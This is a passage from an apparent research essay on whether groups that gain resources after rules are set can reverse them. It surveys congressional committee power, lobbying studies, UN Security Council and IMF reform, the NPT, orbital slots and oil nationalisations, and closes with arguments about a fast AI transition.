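Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, found the same pattern beyond spending, in how far members' bills advanced, how much campaign money members received, and how much clients paid lobbyists who had once worked for those members. Ordinary committee seats usually made little difference, while becoming a chair made a large one. In their summary, *The power of committee chairs*, they point to a chair's practical powers to hire and fire most of the staff, schedule or block hearings, and decide which subcommittee receives a bill.

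LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* compares members' effectiveness before and after they chaired a committee and finds no lasting improvement. A group that loses control of the agenda therefore seems to quickly lose the advantage that came with it, although it keeps any laws it passed while in control.

Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020), in *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, dispute the finding about ordinary seats. Federal spending data combine the influence of many people, and the money may reach a district long after Congress has approved it. Hammond and Rosenstiel therefore repeated the analysis with congressional appropriations for military construction. The spending data showed no effect of committee positions, but the appropriations data gave strong evidence that legislators used those positions to direct money. Ordinary members may thus have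 more influence than Berry and Fowler found, at least in this area.

The president also has proposal power, because he sends Congress the first draft of the budget. Berry, Burden and Howell (2009), in *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, used 24 years of data on federal domestic spending to test who benefits from the power to propose. Their results suggested that the president does and committee chairs do not. Gui and Rothenberg, in *Shaping Appropriations*, measured how far final spending departed from the president's draft. More able subcommittee chairs produced bigger departures, and the ability of ranking minority members also mattered. The ability of ordinary members made no apparent difference.

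Gui and Rothenberg's result counts against the view that resources can always be turned into influence. Skill is a resource, but in their data it affected the budget only when the person who had it held the right post. Likewise, a rich latecomer's lawyers and analysts may achieve little until it has someone in such a post.

The House often bypasses its traditional committee procedures, yet committees still shape legislation. For *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry interviewed congressional staff and examined every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. He concluded that committees can rely on their specialised knowledge instead of those procedures. As in Altfeld and Miller's experiment, information can partly substitute for agenda control. This explanation is more favourable to latecomers, because a group can buy information without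 anyone's consent.

House earmarks for fiscal year 2027 again favor senior appropriators. Robert Aderholt, a Republican who chairs an Appropriations subcommittee, ranked ninth in the House with $71.5 million, and no Democrat was in the top 50 for earmarks secured individually, according to Gulf Today's *Top GOP appropriators dominate earmarks in House bills* (2026). Such rankings reflect which party has the majority, and they cannot separate the effect of the post from the effect of the person who holds it.

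### Donations to people who set the agenda

If a few posts matter this much, a group with money has reason to court the people who hold them. Researchers have mostly failed to find that campaign donations influence recorded votes. A 2003 review reported that in three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect on legislation or seemed to have the opposite effect to the one expected. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies 2017) suggests that donors benefit before the vote, when a committee chair or party leader decides whether a bill reaches one.

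Fouirnaies collected more than 45,000 records of individual legislators' sessions in the 99 American state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2012. He compared what businesses gave to legislators before and after they became a leader or a chair, and subtracted the change for other members of the same chamber. The average legislator received about 1.34 per cent of business donations in the chamber.

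| Change in position | Change in share of business donations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Becoming Speaker or presiding officer | +1.75 |
| Becoming any party leader, on average | +0.87 |
| Becoming any committee chair, on average | +0.17 |
| Becoming chair of the committee that regulates the donor's industry | +0.94 of that industry's donations |

The last row is the most informative, because the pattern would not appear if businesses simply favoured important people. Before a legislator took over a committee, businesses with an interest in its work gave that legislator about 2 per cent of their donations, and other businesses gave about 1.5 per cent. Afterwards, the shares were 3.3 and 1.8 per cent. Energy companies focused on the chair of the energy committee and cared much less about other chairs. Insurers, which the states regulate heavily, responded strongly to changes in leadership,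 while defence companies, which depend on the federal government, hardly responded.

Donors also gave more to Speakers with more formal powers, such as the right to appoint committee chairs. Becoming Speaker was worth about 1.36 points in the chambers where the office was weakest and 2.6 where it was strongest. Fouirnaies warns that formal powers are not randomly distributed, so other differences between chambers may explain the gap.

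The value of party leadership almost tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Leaders may have become more powerful or easier to sway, but parties may also have started choosing leaders who were good at raising money. *Price of Power* (2017), by the campaign group Issue One, describes how both parties in Congress increasingly expect the heads of powerful committees to raise vast sums. Fouirnaies tried to rule out the fundraising explanation by looking only at the weeks after an election, when few legislators are fundraising. He calls the upward trend in those weeks strong, but his estimate of 0.04 points a year, with a standard error of 0.03, is too imprecise to settle the matter.

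Donors spend their own money, so they evidently believe that it buys access to an agenda setter, or at least makes access easier to get, but none of this proves that they got the policies they wanted. A latecomer could give money to the same chairs. Berry and Fowler found that members of Congress often start to receive more just before they become chairs, because well-informed contributors can see who is next.

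Money can also help keep existing rules in place. When states allowed companies to donate unlimited amounts, business donations to party leaders rose to about 4.6 times their earlier level, compared with 3.5 times for chairs and 2.6 times for other legislators. Party leaders and chairs, who could put donation limits back on the agenda, would therefore lose the most from them. Fouirnaies also points out that if donors pay chairs to bury bills, studies of recorded votes will miss the effect because those bills never come to a vote.

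Donations may affect which subjects legislators work on. *Access Scarcity, Legislative Generalization, and the Business-Oriented Shift of the Congressional Agenda* finds that when businesses want more attention than Congress can supply, members who become active in more areas of business receive more in contributions. This fits the idea that money shifts the congressional agenda towards those who have it, although members may have had other reasons to broaden their work.

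### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tested more directly whether the richer side wins. They chose 98 issues in Washington at random, identified who was on each side, and followed the issues for four years. The research magazine Endeavors reports that the team interviewed more than three hundred lobbyists, officials and congressional staff and checked twenty thousand lobbying reports for 2,221 major participants. Leech and Pfaff, who have returned to the same issues twenty years later, describe the study as the largest of its kind and the only one with randomly selected issues.

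Sixty per cent of the campaigns in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50 per cent of the time, while the side with more high-level government officials won 78 per cent.

Money had a weak effect partly because both sides often had a lot of it, as the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in its discussion of the book. If two equally rich groups fight over a rule and their efforts cancel out, the rule stays as it is, so the group that wrote it beats the latecomer. In that case, one would expect a low correlation between money and victory, even if either group would have lost badly without its money.

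Defending a rule also takes less effort than attacking it. In an earlier paper on the same 98 issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of the status quo engaged in far fewer activities than those who challenged it. If two groups have equal budgets, the defender therefore has more left over for other issues.

Yackee (2010), in a review of the book, questioned how much it could establish, because few of its analyses consider several causes at once. Yackee also suggested that the support of government officials might be something lobbyists try to obtain, not a resource they start with. If so, the 78 per cent figure partly describes campaigns that were already succeeding, and money may have helped win the officials over.

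She also asked whether policy change on 40 per cent of issues within four years should count as evidence that the status quo is strong. Four years is a short time for a campaign to overturn a federal policy, and the study found change on significantly more issues after four years than after two. A latecomer that can keep going for decades therefore has better odds than the 60 per cent failure rate suggests. When change did come, it was usually substantial, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), but lobbyists seldom achieved it by reframing the issue, which happened on only four of the 98 issues.

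The sample includes only issues on which somebody was lobbying, and following them for longer would not fill that gap. According to a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers think that money does not lead to victory but does guarantee a chance to take part, and that the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. Bachrach and Baratz raised the same problem of missing issues about New Haven. The researchers' view of money is still fairly good news for a latecomer that has become rich, because if they are right, it can buy that chance.

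### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of why some issues get government attention and others do not. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He asked which subjects took up their time and returned in later years to see what had changed.

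John Kingdon concluded that three processes develop largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to push their proposals, and a proposal has the best chance of success when all three processes come together. Some windows open on a known date, such as when a law is due to expire, while others follow an accident or an unexpected election result. Windows close quickly, so people who start drafting when one opens are usually too late.

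Kingdon called the people who prepare for these moments policy entrepreneurs. In the definition that Gill and colleagues quote, they invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a future return. One success can also open the next policy window. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, advocates used the victory to press for deregulating trucks and railways.

Timing can defeat a well-funded campaign. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how opponents of an excise tax, who had ample resources, tried to get it repealed. The effort failed when the federal budget surplus disappeared, because there was no longer money to replace the lost revenue. The opponents won a partial victory in court six years later. They had enough resources to keep going until they found another route, though not to create an opportunity in Congress.

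Kingdon's interviews are good evidence of how insiders understood their work. He repeated them over four years, so he could record which subjects were rising before anyone knew which would become law. But they are weak evidence of what caused a proposal to succeed. He could not observe the same proposal with and without an open policy window, and a window is easier to recognise after a law has passed. If a proposal fails, one can always say that the window was not really open. He was also unlikely to have interviewed people whose concerns never reached Washington.

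A better test would vary the timing of a decision and keep the proposal the same. Meredith's work on referendum dates comes closer to this than Kingdon's, but it concerns who turns out to vote on a given day, not the rare conditions when a national government reconsiders an old policy.

### Pioneers in markets

A latecomer to a market usually does not need the pioneer's consent to enter. Business researchers nevertheless believed for many years that the first company to sell a new product tended to keep a large share of its market. Much of the evidence came from surveys in which existing businesses described themselves as pioneers or followers. These surveys missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and successful followers might sincerely have described themselves as pioneers.

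Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), used publications from the time each product appeared to identify who had actually been first in 50 product categories. Of these pioneers, 47 per cent had failed, and their average market share was 10 per cent. The companies that led the market during its early growth had a failure rate of 8 per cent and an average share of 28 per cent. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer.

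The comparison overstates how well latecomers do, because Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success, and for each one there may have been several late entrants that nobody remembers. The high failure rate among pioneers does not depend on that comparison, and it is strong evidence against any general rule that the first entrant stays ahead. Disposable nappies are a typical case. Chux sold them for decades before Procter & Gamble introduced Pampers in 1961 and took over the market. Procter & Gamble was also a very large company, so its success shows that a latecomer with plenty of money can win, but it is not evidence of how one with merely equal resources would do.

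In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained when an early lead should last. A pioneer may keep a technological lead if patents protect it or if it learns from experience that rivals cannot copy. It may also take scarce assets, such as the best locations, before anyone else wants them. Its customers may also face costs if they switch suppliers. Without such barriers, followers often have an easier task because they can copy the pioneer's research cheaply, see what customers want, and adopt newer technology while the pioneer is still tied to its old factories.

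Chux had few of these protections. A parent could try another brand of nappy the next day, and no shop needed Chux's permission to stock a rival. The six founding members of the European Economic Community had nearly all of these protections in 1970. Fishing grounds are scarce, a member state could escape the common fishing rules only by leaving the Community, and each of the Six would later have a veto over changes.

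Governments can deliberately create or remove barriers like these. A patent gives its owner a lead that no rival can legally match for up to about twenty years, then expires on a date known in advance. Few of the political decisions in these studies had a known end date. Oregon's safety net lasted only from 1987 through 1990, but the tax limit voters passed in 1990 was still in force when they added another in 1996.

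## International institutions and the countries that grew strong after the rules were made

The closest historical match to a latecomer in a fast AI transition is a state that gains wealth, weapons or technology after others have settled an international rule. Such states can pay for diplomats, try several approaches and wait for decades. Some have overturned the rule, while others have been trying since the 1940s with little success.

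### Permanent seats on the Security Council

In 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China became the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each with a veto over its substantive decisions. Germany and Japan had lost the war, and India was still under British rule. President Roosevelt had favoured a seat for Brazil, but Britain and the Soviet Union opposed it. Today Japan and Germany each pay more of the UN's regular budget than Britain, France or Russia, and India has the largest population in the world.

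Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block any Charter amendment that would change its own privileges or the list of countries with a veto. Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and then two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, to ratify it.

UN members have enlarged the Security Council once. The UN began with 51 members and had more than 110 by 1963. Most of the new members were former colonies in Africa and Asia. That December the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15 by adding four non-permanent seats. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment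 by 31 August 1965, when it came into force.

A large majority can therefore sometimes persuade reluctant veto players, though in this case they gave up little. The five permanent members kept their seats and vetoes, and their only loss was that they now needed four other votes instead of two to pass a resolution. On the same day, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the Economic and Social Council grew from 18 members to 27, and in 1973 it grew to 54. No country has a veto in that body, so a permanent member gives up less by letting others in.

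New permanent seats have proved much harder to get. In 2005 Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, known as the G4, proposed six, including two for Africa, and offered to forgo the veto for at least fifteen years. The African Union wanted new members to have the veto from the start. Italy, Pakistan and several other countries opposed any new permanent seats, and China opposed Japan's bid. The G4 never put the draft to a vote. It failed because countries outside the five permanent members could not agree, so the five never had to decide whether to ratify it.

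The G4's foreign ministers met again in September 2026. IANS's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026) quotes them calling 18 years of negotiations "largely ineffective". They want talks on an actual text and believe most member states support adding both permanent and non-permanent seats. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *G4 countries call for immediate UNSC reform*, they also reminded other members that the Charter does not require consensus for such a reform. Waiting for consensus lets any opponent stop a draft before the Assembly can vote on it. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, distinguishes this stage from ratification, which the permanent members could still refuse even after an overwhelming Assembly vote.

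### China's seat in 1971

One government, the People's Republic of China, did gain a permanent seat and a veto after 1945 without any amendment to the UN Charter. When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated government moved to Taiwan but kept China's place at the UN. From 1951 to 1960 the United States persuaded the General Assembly each year to postpone the question of who should represent China. As support for postponement shrank, the United States instead persuaded the Assembly in 1961 to treat any proposal to change China's representation as an "important question", which needed two thirds of the votes.

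That rule decided the outcome in 1970, when a proposal to seat the People's Republic failed despite a majority of 51 votes to 49. A year later the United States asked the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority to remove Taiwan's government, and lost by 59 votes to 55. The Assembly then passed Resolution 2758, which gave the seat to the People's Republic, by 76 to 35. The resolution received 68 per cent of the votes cast for or against, so it would have passed under either rule. But some delegations may have voted for it only because they could see by then that it would win.

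The People's Republic had become more important since 1949. It tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, visited Beijing in July 1971, which gave America's allies less reason to hold out against seating it. But it was still poor, and Japan, whose economy was more than twice as large, was no closer to a permanent seat. A majority of the Assembly could settle China's case but not Japan's, because the Charter already gave China a permanent seat and members only had to decide which government would fill it. The G4 cannot use this route because they want additional seats.

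Beijing regained all the seat's powers, including the veto, after 22 years without a say. It could reopen resolutions the Council had passed in the meantime only through the ordinary procedure, in which four other countries also had vetoes.

### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded in 1944, lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. Each member has a quota, which determines its contribution and most of its votes. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block any change alone. The IMF cannot alter a member's quota without that member's consent. Reforms therefore give some countries larger increases than others, which shrinks the other countries' shares without cutting anyone's quota.

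The 85 per cent rule dates from a revision in 1978. The founding agreement required 80 per cent of the vote to amend its terms, but by then the American share had fallen to about a fifth. Raising the threshold let the United States keep its veto despite its relative decline.

China's share of IMF quotas has nevertheless grown. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift more than 6 per cent of quota shares towards emerging and developing economies. According to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*, China's share would rise from 3.996 to 6.394 per cent, moving it from sixth-largest member to third. The United States Congress approved the package only in December 2015, and it took effect the next month, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016).

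How much of the early gap remains depends on what share China ought to have. The IMF has a formula that gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its trade and other payments, their variability, and its foreign reserves. Tran (2024), in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, reports that in 2021 the formula gave China 13.7 per cent. If equals would have settled on that share, about three quarters of the gap that existed before 2010 survives:

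(6.389 − 13.715) / (3.996 − 13.715) ≈ 0.75

The formula share rises as China's economy grows, though, so China can win a larger quota and still fall further below that share. Tran also points out that the formula gives the United States, with more than a fifth of the world economy, only 14.9 per cent, partly because a country that issues the main reserve currency has little need to hold reserves. A share that low would end the American veto, which gives the United States a strong reason to refuse it.

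The next realignment of IMF quota shares is some way off. In December 2023, governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes backed a 50 per cent quota increase for every member (IMF, 2023), which would leave each member's share unchanged. The increase has not taken effect because members with 85 per cent of quotas must consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025). The United States was not among them, and without it the total cannot exceed about 82.6 per cent. In May 2026 the IMF moved the deadline for consent to 15 November (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

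The next IMF review, which might shift members' shares, cannot finish until Congress approves the money for the one before it, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). The group's *Spring Meetings 2026 preamble* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for that next review. *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026), the American position paper for the April meetings, promises to seek congressional approval but insists that any realignment use a new formula, which members have yet to agree on. A review of shareholdings at the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, ended the same month with no realignment.

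*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) suggests that changing the decision threshold could be a partial remedy where voting weights are hard to change. But the threshold is also hard to change, because amending the IMF's founding agreement requires three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, according to an IMF table. The United States could therefore block an amendment that would end its veto.

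China has also used its money outside the IMF. Its central bank has agreed to swap currencies with more than forty partners, in arrangements worth over $550 billion in total, and China belongs to a $100 billion reserve arrangement with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Countries that can borrow from Beijing need the IMF less, so these arrangements give China some of the influence that its quota does not. Tran expects more such arrangements and warns that many separate lenders will respond to crises more slowly than one fund would.

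### A cut-off date for nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep nuclear weapons, and they must promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the deadline, China by little more than two years. Amending the treaty requires the agreement of a majority of members, including all five of these nuclear powers and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the time. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

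India, which first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, cannot join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear power without an amendment. It refused to join on any other terms and tested weapons in 1998, which led to sanctions. It had already been cut off from most foreign reactors and fuel for many years because it would not open all its facilities to inspectors.

In 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules for India. India agreed to place its civilian reactors under international inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It now has nuclear weapons and access to most civilian nuclear trade without the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state. In 2016 India applied to join the group, which decides by consensus. China, which joined only in 2004, has led the opposition. A country that joins an institution late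 can therefore block later applicants.

India could build nuclear weapons without breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never signed it. A member that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events threaten its interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and now has nuclear weapons, but it is severely isolated as a result. Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but chose to stay in the treaty under American protection, so their lack of nuclear weapons is weak evidence of whether they could have overturned the rule.

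### Positions in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day and appears to stand still in the sky. Satellites that are close together interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies, so the number of good positions is limited. Countries register positions with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications. Traditionally, a network that registered first had protection from later ones. Countries that could not yet afford satellites feared that the best positions would be taken by the time they could.

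In December 1976 Colombia and other countries on the equator issued the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the orbit above their territory as national property. Their legal case was weak, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims in space, and they had no means of removing satellites placed there without their consent. Other states rejected the claim.

The poorer countries did better inside the ITU, where each member has one vote and nobody has a veto, though conferences try to reach consensus. A conference in 1977 planned positions for television satellites over most of the world outside the Americas. Another in 1988 adopted a plan that reserved at least one position, with frequencies, for every member, including those with no prospect of launching anything soon. The equatorial states lost their claim to ownership, but they shared in guaranteed access before they had the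 resources to use it. The strategy-stealing assumption would suggest the reverse order.

The guarantee covers only certain frequency bands, and first come, first served still governs the rest. Reserved rights can also lose their value while unused, since later networks may raise the level of interference. In 2019 members agreed on a procedure that gave priority to countries whose television positions had suffered badly from such interference.

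A rule that rewards early filing does not always favour the rich. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, registered 16 orbital positions in the late 1980s. After other operators protested, it kept around six and leased them out. Competition has since shifted to lower orbits, where companies run thousands of satellites and no plan reserves a share for latecomers. China, also a latecomer there, filed for nearly 200,000 satellites in December 2025. Operators must now launch their satellites in stages or lose part of their claim, so a filing secures little for an operator that cannot get its satellites launched. Members can revise these rules at the next world radio conference, in Shanghai in late 2027, but they largely settled its agenda at the previous conference, in 2023.

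### Oil concessions

The countries that took over their oil industries in the 1970s did not have to win an international vote, but legally they needed foreign companies' consent to change the terms of their concessions. Between 1901 and the 1930s, governments in Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had signed concessions that gave foreign companies rights to the oil under huge areas for sixty or seventy-five years. The rulers who signed them were poor, and some were under British control.

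Iran tried first, nationalising its oil in 1951. It held the wells and the refinery, but exports nearly stopped because the large oil companies refused to ship or buy the oil. Other producers made up the shortage. In August 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Under a 1954 agreement, Iran formally owned the oil, but a group of foreign companies decided how much to produce.

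Twenty years later the same step succeeded almost everywhere. Algeria took 51 per cent of the French oil companies' operations in 1971, Iraq nationalised its main producer in 1972 and Venezuela took over its industry at the start of 1976. The Saudi government bought out Aramco's American owners in stages, owned the whole company by 1980 and still owns most of it.

By the early 1970s the oil-producing countries had more bargaining power, though their contracts with the companies were no easier to break legally. The United States had no spare production to replace a missing supplier, and there were more independent buyers. The producing countries had trained their own engineers and had been coordinating through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries since 1960. The economist Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described the companies' position as an obsolescing bargain.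 A company can walk away before it drills, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the company has paid for wells and pipelines, it cannot take them with it, so the government can demand better terms.

The reversal was nearly complete, and the producers usually paid the companies less than the companies thought their assets were worth. The producers succeeded because they had the particular resource in dispute and could by then sell it to someone else. They did not need to match the total resources of the companies' home countries, which were much richer and had far stronger armies.

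### How long constitutions last

The most thorough evidence that founding rules are fragile comes from national constitutions, which are often designed to be hard to change. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), collected the constitutions that independent states adopted since 1789 and estimated a median life of 19 years. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, it would be about 3.6 per cent a year, and only about one constitution in six would reach the age of fifty.

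On this evidence, the American constitution, a common example of an early decision that binds later generations, has lasted unusually long. Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if they were more detailed, or if more groups took part in the drafting and in later politics. When a constitution is easy to amend, a group that has grown stronger has less reason to replace it entirely.

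But a new constitution does not necessarily reverse the old one. Drafters copy much of what came before, including presidential powers and provincial boundaries. The people who replace a constitution are often already in office and want another term or a weaker court. The 19-year figure is therefore good evidence that constitutions are not permanent, but much weaker evidence that a group excluded at the founding later got what it wanted. It is also weak evidence about treaties, because a new government can usually rewrite its own country's constitution without asking any other state.

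### Review clauses and expiry dates

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson had proposed a similar lifespan as a deliberate limit. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation stays in the majority for about 19 years, and argued that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Few international rules have an expiry date. More often, the drafters promise latecomers a review of the rules.

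At San Francisco in 1945, many smaller countries objected to the veto, and the great powers offered them a later conference to review the Charter. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* explains that if no conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, Article 109 automatically put the proposal to hold one on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly, with any seven members of the Security Council, could then approve it. At that session, in 1955, the Assembly decided to hold the conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to work out when that would be. The conference has still not met, 81 years after the promise by the count in Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*.

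WFM-IGP, a movement for world federation, still sees an opening. Its *Reviving Article 109* stresses that two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members could call the conference today, and that no permanent member could veto the call. The permanent members therefore could not block discussion of reform, and the meeting might create some of the pressure that worked in 1965. But all five would still have to ratify whatever the conference recommended, and if any refused, the old Charter would stay in force.

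The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members more bargaining power. The superpowers had wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others resisted. Under the final text, a conference held 25 years after the treaty took effect would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Countries without nuclear weapons far outnumbered those with them, so they could have chosen a series of short extensions, each with a new opportunity to bargain.

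In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. More than a hundred states had sponsored the proposal, many of them because they valued the treaty as protection against their neighbours. In return, the states without nuclear weapons received promises of progress on disarmament, a stronger review process, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these commitments specified consequences if the nuclear powers failed to deliver.

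Twenty years later, members were still seeking what they had been promised. The 2015 review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a meeting on the Middle Eastern zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Russia blocked agreement at the next one, in 2022, over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. On 22 May 2026 a third conference in a row ended without an agreed document, mainly because of a sentence about Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks these meetings should not let regional disputes become their focus. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty stayed in force throughout, with the same five recognised nuclear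 powers.

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, which keeps the subject on the agenda but has not sped up quota changes. In April, the IMF (2026) published principles under which quota shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy without "excessive change" in any single review. If members cannot agree, the existing quotas continue.

In Hong Kong, a lease's expiry date favoured the country that grew strong later. In 1898 a weak China leased Britain the New Territories, most of the colony's land, for 99 years. It had already ceded Hong Kong Island and Kowloon permanently. By the early 1980s, both sides could see that the lease would end in 1997 unless China renewed it, and that the rest of the colony could hardly manage alone. Britain agreed in 1984 to return the whole colony. China had other advantages, since it supplied much of Hong Kong's water and had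 an army next door. But the expiry date entitled China to the New Territories without British consent, and it forced Britain to negotiate over the ceded territory as well.

The effect of a review or expiry clause depends on its reversion point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no new agreement. A failed review usually leaves the old rule in place, while an expired lease returns the land to its owner. Latecomers who would benefit from an expiry can also bargain that advantage away, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 and Britain did with its fishing waters before the 2026 deadline.

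### What separates reversal from deadlock

| Early decision | Latecomer | What a change requires | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent UN seats, 1945 | Germany, Japan, India, Brazil | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | No new permanent seats |
| Taiwan's hold on China's seat, from 1949 | People's Republic of China | A vote of the General Assembly | Fully reversed in 1971 |
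| IMF quotas, from 1944 | China | 85 per cent of votes | Partial shift in 2016 |
| Nuclear status, 1968 | India | A majority, including all five nuclear powers | Rule unchanged, but India has the weapons |
| Orbital positions, from the 1960s | Developing countries | Agreement at a conference without vetoes | Positions reserved in some bands |
| Oil concessions, 1901 to the 1930s | Oil-producing states | The company's consent, or a takeover | Mostly reversed in the 1970s |

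Physical control of what was in dispute helped the oil producers, and it helped China in Hong Kong. It was not enough for Iran in 1951, which held the oil but could not sell it. The equatorial states had no control over the orbit they claimed.

Being able to act outside an institution helped individual countries get what they wanted more than it helped them change the rules they disliked. India got nuclear weapons and China built its own network of credit without needing permission, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IMF's voting shares stayed much the same. The threat to leave may have had some effect on the IMF's concessions, but nobody can measure it from the outcome alone. The G4 have no comparable option, because a rival Security Council would have authority only if other countries accepted it.

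Dozens of newly independent countries changed the balance of votes, and the resulting majorities reversed the decision on China's seat and secured the orbital plan. Votes differed from money or territory as a resource because a poor country's vote counted as much as a rich one's. Where each country that benefits from a rule can veto its repeal, latecomers have so far obtained only changes that left the main privilege intact, such as more non-permanent seats or an IMF share too small to threaten the American veto.

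This pattern fits veto-player models, but that is weak evidence, because three possible explanations and a few exceptions could account for almost any set of six cases. The explanations also overlap. The producers controlled the oil, and it was inside their borders, where no other state had a vote. One of the clearest reversals is also poor evidence for the power of resources, because China won in 1971 with other countries' votes, when it was far poorer than the countries that opposed it.

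These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember the Security Council because the dispute has lasted eighty years, and the oil nationalisations because they shook the world economy. Few books cover a tariff schedule that members quietly revised when a new exporter grew, or a river treaty that nobody has challenged. Leaving out the quiet revisions makes early rules look more durable than they are, while leaving out the unchallenged treaties exaggerates how often latecomers contest the rules. It is also impossible to count the countries that never asked for a change because they expected to be refused.

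Elkins and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from every constitution they could identify, whether or not it lasted. A comparable study of treaties would first list the rules, then find the countries that later caught up with the founders, and record which of them wanted a change, what they offered for it and how long they waited.

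## Arguments and models about a fast AI transition

Successful oil nationalisations came twenty years after Iran's failed one, and the People's Republic of China waited twenty-two years for its UN seat. Some researchers doubt that latecomers to a fast AI transition would have that much time. Some of their arguments imply that a latecomer would never catch up with its rivals, while others imply that it could catch up and still be unable to reverse their decisions. The difference matters because a group that never catches up provides no evidence about whether catching up would have helped. The evidence consists of reasoning, worked examples and one simulation.

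### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the total amount humans can do. Once AI does as much research as people do, overall research effort would therefore grow much faster. An intelligence explosion is a surge of this kind in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

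To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour limit would have led to a different and much riskier choice.

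If people and institutions sped up as much as technology, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not keep up. They compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Slow institutions make a bad rule harder to correct in time. The radio conferences that can revise the rules for satellite orbits meet about every four years. If change came ten times faster than usual, about forty years' worth would happen between conferences. But a new rule that takes years to negotiate might also arrive too late to bind anyone. A fast transition therefore makes the rules that exist when it starts matter more, along with whatever people are free to do where there is no rule.

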